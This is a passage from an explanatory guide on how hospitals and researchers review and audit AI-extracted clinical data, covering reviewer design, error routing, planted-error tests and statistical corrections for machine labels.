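Reviewers who answer before seeing the model's output take about as long as they would without a model, but that may matter little for complicated charts. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Communications*, Parikh, Kolla and Beothy had research staff check whether 355 cancer patients met criteria for clinical trials. Staff with AI assistance judged 76.5% of charts correctly, compared with 71.1% for staff without it. Both groups took between 37 and 38 minutes per chart. The researchers also found that automation bias limited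 performance on some kinds of question.

A cheaper compromise is to have reviewers choose between two conflicting model answers. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which deals with historical documents, argues that this reduces the influence of a single suggestion. The method can't help when both models give the same wrong answer.

### Source quotations

A reviewer who can see the supporting sentence can check many labels in seconds. Clinicians who tried an extraction tool in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) particularly liked being able to jump from an answer to its context, but they still expected a person would have to double-check the results.

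A confirmed quotation can make a reviewer too confident. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fills in a 133-column table from reports of prostate cancer trials and gives a page and quotation for every value. When a model reread the cited pages, it reproduced 98.9% of the values, but the table's overall accuracy was 91.7%. Part of the gap comes from cells that the system wrongly left empty. A number can also be on the cited page but measure something different from what belongs in the column.

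Reviewers should see the quotation in its original document, with the heading and neighbouring sentences. If they change a value, they should attach their own quotation, as reviewers do in the system that Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) describe in *EviStreams*. An auditor can then check the reviewer's values as easily as the model's.

### One reader or two

If each reviewer catches 70% of errors, two working independently would together miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3), but two who start from the same model answer are likely to overlook many of the same mistakes. In EviStreams, which was built for the American Dental Association's guidelines, two reviewers fill in a form without seeing each other's entries, and a third person settles their differences. But both reviewers see the AI's answer from the start, so when they agree, they may simply be agreeing with the model. Kosuri and colleagues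 acknowledge this weakness.

A team can get a more independent comparison with fewer staff if one person answers without seeing the model's output and the model acts as the second reader. An adjudicator then looks only at the differences. The adjudicator shouldn't assume that the person is right. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* cites a study of hospital quality reporting in which manual reviewers' mistakes caused four of ten disagreements.

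The rule for calling in an adjudicator also needs testing. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators from a rotating pool of ten scored each of an AI system's decisions about patients' care. A senior physician decided the cases where the scores were far apart and reviewed a random 10% of the others. If the physician often changes the scores in such a random sample, too few cases are reaching adjudication.

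### Everything, a routed share or a random sample

A simple formula helps a team compare these options:

errors remaining = N × e × (1 − r × d)

Here N is the number of outputs, e the error rate, r the share of errors that reach a reviewer, and d the share of those that the reviewer corrects. The example below uses invented figures for 10,000 labels, 9% of them wrong.

| | Read everything | Read the riskiest 2,000 |
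|---|---|---|
| Errors that reach a reviewer | 900 (r = 1) | 585 (r = 0.65) |
| Share of those corrected (d) | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Errors remaining | 270 | 432 |
| Time at one minute per label | 167 hours | 33 hours |

In the example, d is higher for the shorter queue because its reviewers are less tired and more than one in four of its labels contains an error. If fatigue from reading all 10,000 labels reduced the share of errors reviewers caught to 52%, both options would leave 432 errors.

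The formula leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. If reviewers wrongly change 0.5% of correct labels, reading everything adds about 45 errors and reading only the queue adds seven.

Under routing, 315 of the remaining errors are in the 8,000 labels that nobody reads. A random audit of 400 of these labels should therefore find about 16 errors. If it finds 36, the unread labels are as bad as the average, and the routing is no better than chance. A count of 16 is compatible with roughly 200 to 510 errors among the unread labels. The auditors must assign their own labels without seeing the model's, because if they overlook errors too, the routing will look better than it is.

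Routing can be much less effective in practice than in this example. Ahuja and colleagues had one model extract the same trial data twice, once from the whole document and once by searching it. The system sent a cell for review if the two answers differed or if a further check failed to reproduce the value. These cells made up 15.6% of the table but contained only 40% of the errors. Correcting every error in them would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while doing the same for an equal number of randomly chosen cells would raise it to 93.0%. If the reviewer corrected only 70% of the errors in the cells sent for review, the formula gives an accuracy of about 94%.

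Many of the other errors were in cells that both extractions left empty. Reviewing those cells as well would raise accuracy to 98.0%, but reviewers would have to read 63.4% of the table. A team that sends only disagreements to reviewers should therefore audit empty cells separately.

Routing should be tested on local data before anyone relies on it, as Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) advise in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, a study of logic exercises. The test also has to be large enough to show whether the model makes more errors on the items it is least confident about. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, reviewers upheld a model's decision on 35 of the 40 items with the lowest confidence and on all 24 items chosen at random. With only 24 random items, the true error rate among the rest could still be as high as 12.5%, the same as the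 rate found among the low-confidence items.

Masimov and colleagues audited 100 claims that their automated judge had accepted and found five errors. After weighting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimated that 3.2% of all 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 claims, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. Two answers gave the same wrong heart-rate threshold, 175 beats per minute instead of 170. A repeated mistake like this is worth searching for in the unread outputs.

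Reviewers can also prioritise the most important material. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* recommends that people check the main outcomes of the most influential trials and a sample of borderline studies, because rechecking everything would take up the time saved. The tool it discusses had a precision of only about 72% when extracting numbers, so a person should confirm every number that could change a recommendation.

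### EndoExtract

In *EndoExtract*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) describe an interface that directs reviewers to particular fields. They first watched two research assistants copy findings from endometriosis ultrasound reports into spreadsheets. The assistants trusted measurements but doubted passages that needed clinical judgement. The assistants also said that long sessions tired them and made mistakes more likely.

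EndoExtract requires a person to review five interpretive fields, such as the type of endometriosis and whether there are nodules on the bowel. One click opens the original report with the supporting sentence highlighted. The system fills in more than 150 other fields, which users can edit but don't have to review. It processes up to 5,000 reports in the background, so people can review the results at their own pace. The designers left out detailed confidence scores so that users wouldn't have to keep judging the model's uncertainty.

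Four specialists discussed EndoExtract at a workshop. The highlighting made it easier to find evidence and let people skim some sections. The main worries about adopting the system were that it could fabricate information and that its visual cues and automatic checks could falsely reassure users, leading them to skim too much and miss errors. Leaving a field blank seemed more honest than filling it with an unsupported value, but users wanted the system to mark the blanks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that EndoExtract does not yet limit skimming.

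The team's accuracy figures support the worry about false reassurance. In their companion study, Li and colleagues found that the same model did well on numbers and dates but was right only 77.3% of the time on fields with a fixed list of options, which made up most of the form. If EndoExtract uses the same form, most of the fields it leaves unreviewed are of the type the model handles worst. The designers chose the five fields for review based on their importance and on what users distrusted. A team that copies the interface should choose fields using error rates it has measured for each one.

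### Time, rotation and planted errors

The team can time careful reviewers in a pilot, including the time they need to open the chart, and plan the rota around that figure. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* cites a rehabilitation service where the median time to complete a discharge summary fell from 23 minutes to 10 with AI. Nine of the 11 summaries sampled for safety contained at least one error that a therapist needed to check. If a manager then reduced the 10 minutes to five, therapists would probably spend less time checking.

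There is little evidence on safe workloads, so each team has to find its own limit. One way is to compare how many errors reviewers catch in the first and last hours of a session. If the queue grows beyond what staff can read at a safe pace, the software should hold the unread outputs. Releasing them would turn a full review into a partial one without anyone having decided to make that change.

Rotating reviewers between sets of questions gives them a change of task, and a newcomer may notice a mistake that the usual reviewer has come to accept. Rotation should not be too frequent, because reviewers need time to learn the rules for each set. They should also work through some charts without the model, to maintain the skill they need to check its output.

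Planting errors is a direct way to measure d, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Software alters some correct outputs and records whether reviewers notice. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, d is about 70%, with a plausible range of 56% to 81%. The planted errors should resemble those found in audits, including omissions, or the test will mostly measure how well people spot oddities. Airport security uses a similar method, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

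Schroeder and colleagues mixed two check questions into each worker's batch of 20 excerpts, and workers failed 11.6% of them. The failure rate was similar with and without AI suggestions. But nearly everyone had agreed on these questions in an earlier test, so they measured basic attention, not the ability to find a subtle error.

A planted error must never reach a patient's record. For registry labels, the software can restore the original value whatever the reviewer does. For summaries, testing reviewers on old charts in a separate session is safer, because on the ward another doctor might open the altered draft. Reviewers should know that the tests happen. The team should use the results to adjust workloads and training rather than to punish anyone, since reviewers who fear punishment may look for planted errors and neglect real ones.

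### What happens to a rejected output

Reviewers who reject an output should record what is wrong, the correct answer and the evidence for it. Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of feedback on AI systems making a series of decisions about a patient's care. After a system's first error, the researchers either told it only that its decision had not been accepted, or explained the problem, the right action and the reason.

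The error was gone by the next decision in 73.6% of cases after an explanation, compared with 24.8% after a rejection without one. However, a new and potentially unsafe problem appeared within two decisions after 30.2% of explanations, compared with 19.7% of rejections without one.

Those systems recommended tests and treatments, so the figures may not apply to summaries, but the risk of new errors does. If a model rewrites a summary after a correction, the reviewer has to read the whole text again. It is usually simpler for the reviewer to edit only the wrong sentence.

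When software can't confirm an answer, it should send the answer to a person rather than delete it. Ahuja and colleagues tried a version of their system that removed any value the checking model failed to reproduce, and 53% of the removed values were correct.

The team then needs to find out whether the model misread one document or the instructions were unclear. When Kosuri and colleagues examined 1,003 differences between AI answers and data from published reviews, they attributed 68% to problems such as errors in the reference data, ambiguous wording or different conventions, and 30% to the model. Adding hints, rules and examples to the instructions raised Claude's F1 score on one difficult form from 0.247 to 0.724.

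In EviSearch, a correction that clarifies what a column means becomes part of the written guidance for later extractions. Several rounds of such changes raised the system's accuracy from 89.9% to 91.7%. After changing an instruction, a team should rerun earlier outputs that might contain the fault that prompted the change. This requires keeping the model's answer, each reviewer's entry and the final decision.

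### A randomised trial of AI screening with staff review

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested a partial review in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in February 2025. Researchers screening patients for a heart failure trial randomly assigned 4,476 people to manual screening by staff or to screening by RECTIFIER, a tool that uses a language model to check clinical notes against the heart failure trial's criteria. Staff then briefly reviewed the charts the tool had marked eligible.

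Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* reports that screening with the AI tool identified 458 eligible patients, compared with 284 for manual screening. The groups were almost the same size, with 2,242 and 2,234 patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment*. The people who phoned eligible patients didn't know which method had found them. In the AI group, 35 eligible patients (7.6%) enrolled, compared with 19 (6.7%) in the manual group, so the extra patients seem to have been about as suitable and willing as the rest.

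Screening lasted for a set period, so the tool's lead may come largely from speed and isn't evidence that staff misjudged the charts they read. Staff reviewed only the patients the tool had accepted, so the number of eligible people it rejected is unknown. The researchers found no significant differences by race, gender or ethnicity among those who enrolled, but 54 people are too few to rule such differences out. Three of the researchers have shares in AIwithCare.

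In the formula, r was 1 for patients wrongly marked eligible and 0 for those wrongly marked ineligible. This design is reasonable for recruitment if someone also audits a sample of the patients marked ineligible.

### When to reduce review

A team can consider reading fewer answers to a particular question when all of these conditions hold:

1. An error would not change anyone's care, coverage or safety, or a consequential finding, before someone could correct it.
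2. In a blind audit, the top of the plausible range for the error rate is below a limit that the team set beforehand.
3. The remaining errors don't share a cause or fall mainly on one group of patients.
4. Reviewers now correct very little, or their changes are wrong about as often as they are right.

The audit usually has to be larger than people expect. In the cardiac registry study, the models made no errors on 61 questions, but there were only about 25 patients, so the true error rate on any one of those questions could still be around 12%. To support an error limit of 1% on a question, the team needs about 300 answers to it without an error.

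The team can then reduce review in stages, for example from every answer to half of them, and later to a random sample. It can also reduce review for some answers before others, for example by no longer checking "yes" while still checking "no". The team should return to full review if the supplier changes the model, the hospital changes its note templates, or an audit finds more errors than the limit allows.

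Li and colleagues suggest leaving reliable fields, such as dates and numbers, to automatic checks and having a person review only the exceptions. Only eight of the 185 fields on their form are of this kind, so this would save little time. Larger savings would have to come from fields with fixed options, each of which needs its own evidence that it is reliable.

The strongest argument for removing routine review altogether is that people may perform no better than AI in practice. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that the AI tool RECTIFIER was 97.9% to 100% accurate on 13 eligibility criteria, while trained staff were 91.7% to 100% accurate. In *Translating evidence into practice*, an adapted tool called TrialGPT found nine of 11 eligible patients, while manual screening found four, though TrialGPT also wrongly accepted slightly more people.

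If a model is clearly better than the available reviewers, many of their changes will make its answers worse. Rechecking good answers also takes time that reviewers could spend screening other patients. Some of those patients would have qualified for a trial, but a count of the model's errors won't include them.

This argument is persuasive when the hospital has shown that the model does better than its own staff on the question being asked. The same result can't be assumed for similar work elsewhere. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that, in the cancer trial, the AI alone was less accurate than human reviewers, and people with AI did best. The AI's developer funded that study. Even a model that does better than staff on average can repeat one mistake across thousands of charts. A hospital that stops checking individual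 answers should therefore still audit a random sample and give someone the authority to bring the checks back.

### A design for discharge summaries

Suppose the hospital that treated the 68-year-old woman sends out 20,000 summaries a year, and 2% of the drafts contain a serious error. The family doctors who receive the summaries don't have the chart, so someone must read every draft (r = 1). If reviewers correct half of the 400 drafts with serious errors, the other 200 still go out with errors.

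1. **Reviewer.** The discharging doctor can edit, reject or delay the summary. A pharmacist separately checks the drug list for patients with several changes.
2. **Before the draft appears.** The doctor opens the allergy field, the drug chart, the latest notes and any late results. The doctor then enters the patient's drug reactions, the drugs started or stopped, and anything still to be done. Only then does the software show the draft and highlight any differences.
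3. **Evidence.** Each statement links to its source note. Beside the draft is a list of important facts from the notes that it seems to lack. This gives the doctor, who took over the ward the day before, a second chance to notice the woman's penicillin reaction if nobody added it to the allergy field.
4. **Time.** The hospital allows the time it measured in its pilot. If that is 15 minutes, eight discharges need two hours. When the ward is too busy, the doctor writes a short note with the drugs, allergies and urgent plans, and the full summary follows after a proper review.
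5. **Rejection.** The doctor corrects wrong sentences directly and writes the summary from the chart if the draft is poor. A named safety lead reads the recorded reasons every week and looks for the same fault in other summaries.
6. **Testing the review.** Each month a second clinician compares 100 drafts and their signed versions with the charts. Twice a year, doctors review old charts with planted errors, at least half of them omissions.

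If these steps raised d from 0.5 to 0.7, the number of serious errors sent out would fall from 200 to 120 a year. The hospital can use the monthly audits to check whether that has happened.

### A design for the registry form

The registry team should sort questions by each question's own error rate. In the cardiac registry study, the 26 questions on timing and clinical interpretation were a sixth of the 157 tested but produced about half of the errors, based on category averages. Sorting by category alone would miss some error-prone questions, however. The models were right about a previous heart attack for only 68% of patients, although that question belongs to a category that averaged 95%.

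1. **Questions with high error rates.** A certified abstractor answers from the chart and cites the evidence. The software then reveals the model's answer and quotation. A second abstractor settles any difference, and a cardiologist decides if it turns on clinical judgement.
2. **Other questions.** An abstractor sees the model's answer beside its source, but only if it fails a rule, a second model disagrees, or the answer is "not mentioned".
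3. **Audit.** Every quarter, abstractors answer a random 400 of the unread items without seeing the model's answers. A question with too many errors moves to the first group.
4. **Workload.** Abstractors change question groups every few months and complete one whole chart a week without the model. The software plants about 50 errors a quarter in the queue and restores the correct values before submission.
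5. **Rejection.** The database keeps the old value, the new one, the evidence and the reason. If the codebook or the choice of documents caused the error, the team fixes it and reruns the affected patients before it submits their data.

For the woman, the abstractor answers "yes" to a previous heart attack because the heart scan showed an old scar. The model, which received only the discharge summary, outputs "no". The second abstractor compares the two quotations, applies the rule that a cardiologist's assessment takes precedence, and keeps "yes". The team then adds cardiology notes to the model's input for this question.

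Without review, about 13 answers per patient would be wrong or missing, based on the category averages. Review would reduce this to about four if the first group contained only the 26 timing and interpretation questions, abstractors removed 90% of the errors there, routing found 60% of the other errors, and reviewers corrected 80% of those. For comparison, the two certified abstractors in the study initially disagreed on three or four answers per form.

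## Correcting statistics computed from machine labels

Even well-reviewed registry forms contain a few wrong answers, and a research database of unreviewed machine labels will contain many more. Researchers use these labels to estimate how common a disease is or to test whether a drug causes harm. Errors that matter little in any one record can make the results badly wrong, because the errors often don't cancel out.

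Suppose a model labels 100,000 patients for a condition that 2% of them have. The model's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 97%.

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 1,800 | 2,940 | 4,740 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 95,060 | 95,260 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The model labels 96.9% of patients correctly. But it flags 4.74% of all patients, more than double the true share, and only 38% of those it flags have the condition. False positives and false negatives would cancel out only if specificity were about 99.8%.

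Adding more records would not correct the error. The usual 95% interval around 4.74% runs from about 4.6% to 4.9%, so a researcher who ignored the labelling errors would be very confident in a wrong figure.

### Errors that differ between groups

When a model makes errors at the same rates in two groups, the difference between the groups looks smaller than it is. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that the apparent difference is the true one multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Here the multiplier is 0.87, so the difference shrinks but keeps its direction. If the condition affects 2% of one group and 4% of another, the model flags 4.74% and 6.48%, and a doubled risk looks like an increase of 37%.

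Errors that are more common in one group than another can make the groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose the condition affects 2% of patients at each of two hospitals, but the second hospital's notes include a standard checklist that lowers the model's specificity to 95%. The model then flags 4.74% of patients at the first hospital and 6.70% at the second, so the second appears to have 41% more cases. If the hospitals are the same size, the model still labels 96% of patients correctly overall.

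Uneven errors can also hide a drug's side effects. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a trial in which the drug multiplied the odds of an adverse event by 2.7. Labels with random errors reduced the estimate to 1.9. Labels that missed events mainly among treated patients reduced it to 1.4, and labels that missed them mainly in the control group raised it to 4.2. The labels with random errors were less accurate overall than those with uneven errors but distorted the estimate less.

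The same problem can occur with real patient data. In *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies*, Xie, Simpson and colleagues (2026) studied 1,026 patients taking cancer drugs that activate the immune system, to see whether those who already had an autoimmune disease were more likely to suffer immune side effects. Using labels that software derived from diagnosis codes, without a language model, they estimated a 53% higher risk (95% interval 12% to 109%). Using full chart review, they found no clear difference (7% lower, with an interval from 33% lower to 29% higher).

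The autoimmune label matched the charts for 92% of patients, but answering "no" for everyone would also have been right 92% of the time, because only 80 patients had an autoimmune disease. The codes identified about a quarter of those 80. The side-effect label matched the charts for only 59% of patients.

Missing answers can also distort a comparison. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a paper on classifying people by name, points out that accuracy figures usually leave out the cases a model declines to label, and that these cases may be concentrated in some groups. Similarly, a researcher who drops every "not mentioned" from a health dataset keeps only the patients whose notes cover the question.

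### Working back from known error rates

If researchers know a model's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true share of cases with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0174 ÷ 0.87, which is exactly 2%. But the result depends heavily on the specificity.

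| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated share with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% (correct) | 2.00% |
| 90% | 96% | 0.86% |
| 90% | 98% | 3.11% |
| 89% | 97% | 2.02% |
| 91% | 97% | 1.98% |

A one-percentage-point error in specificity more than halves the estimate or raises it by over half, while the same error in sensitivity barely changes it. If the researchers assumed a specificity of 95%, the formula would give a negative number of patients. Teams usually replace a negative result with zero, which introduces another error. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), on surveys of COVID-19 antibodies, found in simulations that the method overestimated low prevalence when specificity was 95% or less, largely because negative results were replaced with zero.

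To measure a specificity of 97% to within one point, a team needs to check about 1,100 patients without the condition. Many validation samples are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula with GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of items from different peer reviewers were similar. GPT-5.4's specificity was 97%, but this was measured on only 94 dissimilar pairs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. With that much uncertainty, the estimate in the example could be anything from zero to about 4%. The study carried this uncertainty through to its final intervals, as any user of the formula should.

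The formula also assumes that the error rates apply to the patients under study, but a specificity measured at another hospital may not apply to them. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes* therefore favours a validation sample drawn from the study's own patients. Without one, researchers can at least repeat the analysis with a range of plausible error rates and report how much the result changes.

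### Correcting with a random hand-labelled sample

A team that can label a random sample by hand doesn't need to know the model's error rates beforehand. Prediction-powered inference takes the average of the model's labels across all records and adds the sample's average difference, human label minus machine label. Labellers should follow the usual procedure for a reference standard, and the sample should exclude any records used to develop the prompt.

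Suppose people label 1,000 random records and find 18 patients with the condition. The model flags 43 of the same 1,000, including 16 of the 18. The corrected estimate is 4.74% + (1.8% − 4.3%), or 2.24%.

The simple correction removes the bias but is less precise than using the hand labels alone. Its standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies from one random sample to another, is about 0.56 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for the hand labels. In an average sample of 1,000 patients, about 20 have the condition, but the human and machine labels differ for about 31. The simple correction has to estimate the rate of those disagreements, which vary more from sample to sample than the number of cases does.

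In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) solve this by giving the machine labels a weight, λ:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (machine average in all records − machine average in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple correction, and setting λ = 0 ignores the model. The best λ for an average is the covariance of the human and machine labels divided by the variance of the machine labels, reduced slightly to allow for the size of the sample relative to the whole dataset. Here, a flagged patient is only about 38 percentage points more likely to have the condition than an unflagged one, so each flag should count as about 0.37 of a case (λ ≈ 0.37) instead of a whole one.

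The model flagged 4.3% of patients in the sample and 4.74% in the full dataset, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few cases. To allow for this, the weighted method raises the human figure from 1.8% to 1.96%.

| Method | Estimate in this example | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels alone | 4.74% | 0.07, but badly biased |
| Hand labels alone | 1.80% | 0.44 |
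| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the same sample | 2.31% | 0.64 |
| Simple correction | 2.24% | 0.56 |
| Weighted correction | 1.96% | 0.36 |

Without the model, a team would need about 1,480 hand labels to reach a standard error of 0.36 points. The 100,000 machine labels therefore reduce the error as much as about 480 extra hand labels would. A better model, with a specificity of 99.5%, would lower the standard error to about 0.24 points, which would take more than 3,200 hand labels to reach without a model.

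The team can also gain precision by choosing which records to label. If it labels 500 random flagged records and 500 random unflagged ones, then weights each group by its true size, the standard error falls to about 0.22 points. But the 500 unflagged records will contain only about one missed case on average, and each one found raises the estimate by 0.19 points, so the team needs an interval designed for very small counts.

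### Regressions

Besides counting cases, most studies use regression to estimate how an outcome varies with treatment, age and other factors. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which extends the use of a hand-labelled sample to these regressions.

First, a program learns from the hand labels how likely each patient is to have the condition, given the machine label and other known facts. Researchers then calculate a corrected value for every patient:

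- For a patient whom nobody checked, it is the predicted probability.
- For a checked patient, it is the prediction plus (human label − prediction) ÷ the chance that the team would select that patient for checking.

In the example, a flagged patient has a predicted probability of 0.38, and each record has a 1% chance of selection. A checked patient without the condition gets a value of 0.38 − 38, or −37.62, and one with it gets 0.38 + 62, or 62.38. These values make no sense for a single person, but the average across many patients is right because each checked patient stands in for 100 similar ones. The researchers then run the regression on the corrected values.

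In a large enough sample, this correction removes the bias even if the model makes more errors in some groups than in others. The researchers must know each record's chance of being selected for hand-labelling, and no record's chance can be zero. Corrections from a queue of doubtful outputs aren't enough by themselves, because the other outputs had no chance of being checked. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises making sure that the hand-labelled sample covers every group the study will compare.

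In a regression simulated by Egami and colleagues with labels that were 90% accurate, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested the correction on 18 real collections of text. In one, an older model detected misinformation with 78% accuracy, and its estimate of the prevalence of misinformation was off by nine percentage points. With 100 hand labels, the correction removed almost all of this bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand labels alone. Where the model was only 57% accurate, the improvement over hand labels alone almost disappeared (4.9 points against 5.0).

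Xie and colleagues' correction, designed for studies of when an event happens, had a similarly modest benefit. When about 15% of patients had their charts fully reviewed, its estimates were on average close to those from reviewing every chart. But its interval for the effect of autoimmune disease was only 6% narrower than the interval from the reviewed charts alone.

Egami and colleagues' method applies when the label is the outcome. When the label is a possible cause, such as smoking, researchers need a different correction. Those who buy extracted data often can't make one, because suppliers may report sensitivity, specificity or F1 but keep the validation records. Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, shows that two datasets with identical scores can bias a study differently. Sondhi asks suppliers to report how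 well the extracted variables, taken together, predict each true value. In a simulation, the estimate of one effect was about half the true size before correction and within 3% of the true size afterwards. The correction assumes that extraction errors don't depend on the patient's outcome, which could be false if sicker patients have longer notes.

### The "LLM hacking" study

Researchers also have to choose a model and a prompt, and the labels depend on both. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often these choices lead to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models and several prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos are more right-wing on economics than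 Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the machine labels showed a significant difference where the human labels did not, showed none where the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

The error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, found a difference in 26% of cases where there was none. It missed 32% of real differences and reversed the direction of 4%. Random labels had an overall error rate of 53%, so the smallest models were hardly better.

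A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. At least one combination produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of hypotheses and reversed it for 68.3%. Using only the seven best models reduced the 94.4% to about 70% and the 98.1% to about 68%. At least one combination also gave the correct conclusion for more than 96% of hypotheses, but a researcher without human labels could not have known which one.

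Mixing hand labels with uncorrected machine labels produced false differences in 30–38% of cases, compared with about 10% when using 100 hand labels alone. Two correction methods also lowered the rate, design-based supervised learning substantially and the related confidence-driven inference to the intended 5%. But these corrections missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture did. With 1,000 hand labels and no model, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used machine labels.

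That last result may not apply to a large hospital database. In this study, hand labels could cover up to 70% of a collection, which left little for the machine labels to add. Small samples also explain many of the missed differences, since even 100 perfect labels would miss many real ones. The texts were not medical, and developers have since replaced the models. Newer models may make fewer errors, but accuracy alone gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 93% still led to them half the time.

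Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the model, prompt and statistical test before seeing any results, and report every combination they try. Health researchers can do this with little extra work. They should also plan their hand-labelled sample at the same stage, because without one they cannot tell which of two conflicting results is closer to the truth.

### Patients who stay mislabelled

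Correction changes the estimate from 4.74% to about 2%, but it doesn't change the labels in the database. The model's list still includes 2,940 people who don't have the condition and omits 200 who do. If a clinic used the list to invite patients for treatment, 62% of the letters would go to people without the condition.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, advise against relying on machine labels for high-stakes decisions about individuals, including clinical diagnosis. *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a system that tracks symptoms in a rare genetic disorder. Its developers recommend it for finding notes that a person should read and for estimating rates across a population, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel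 out. But in the worked example, false positives outnumber missed cases by almost 15 to one, so most of the errors don't cancel out. The Rett system also lacked human reference labels for 17 of its 18 symptoms, so nobody could correct those rates in the ways described here.

Individual labels improve only when someone reads the records. Checking the records of all 4,740 flagged patients at one minute each would take 79 hours and could remove most of the false positives. Finding the 200 missed patients would mean reading the other 95,260 records, which would take nearly 1,600 hours.
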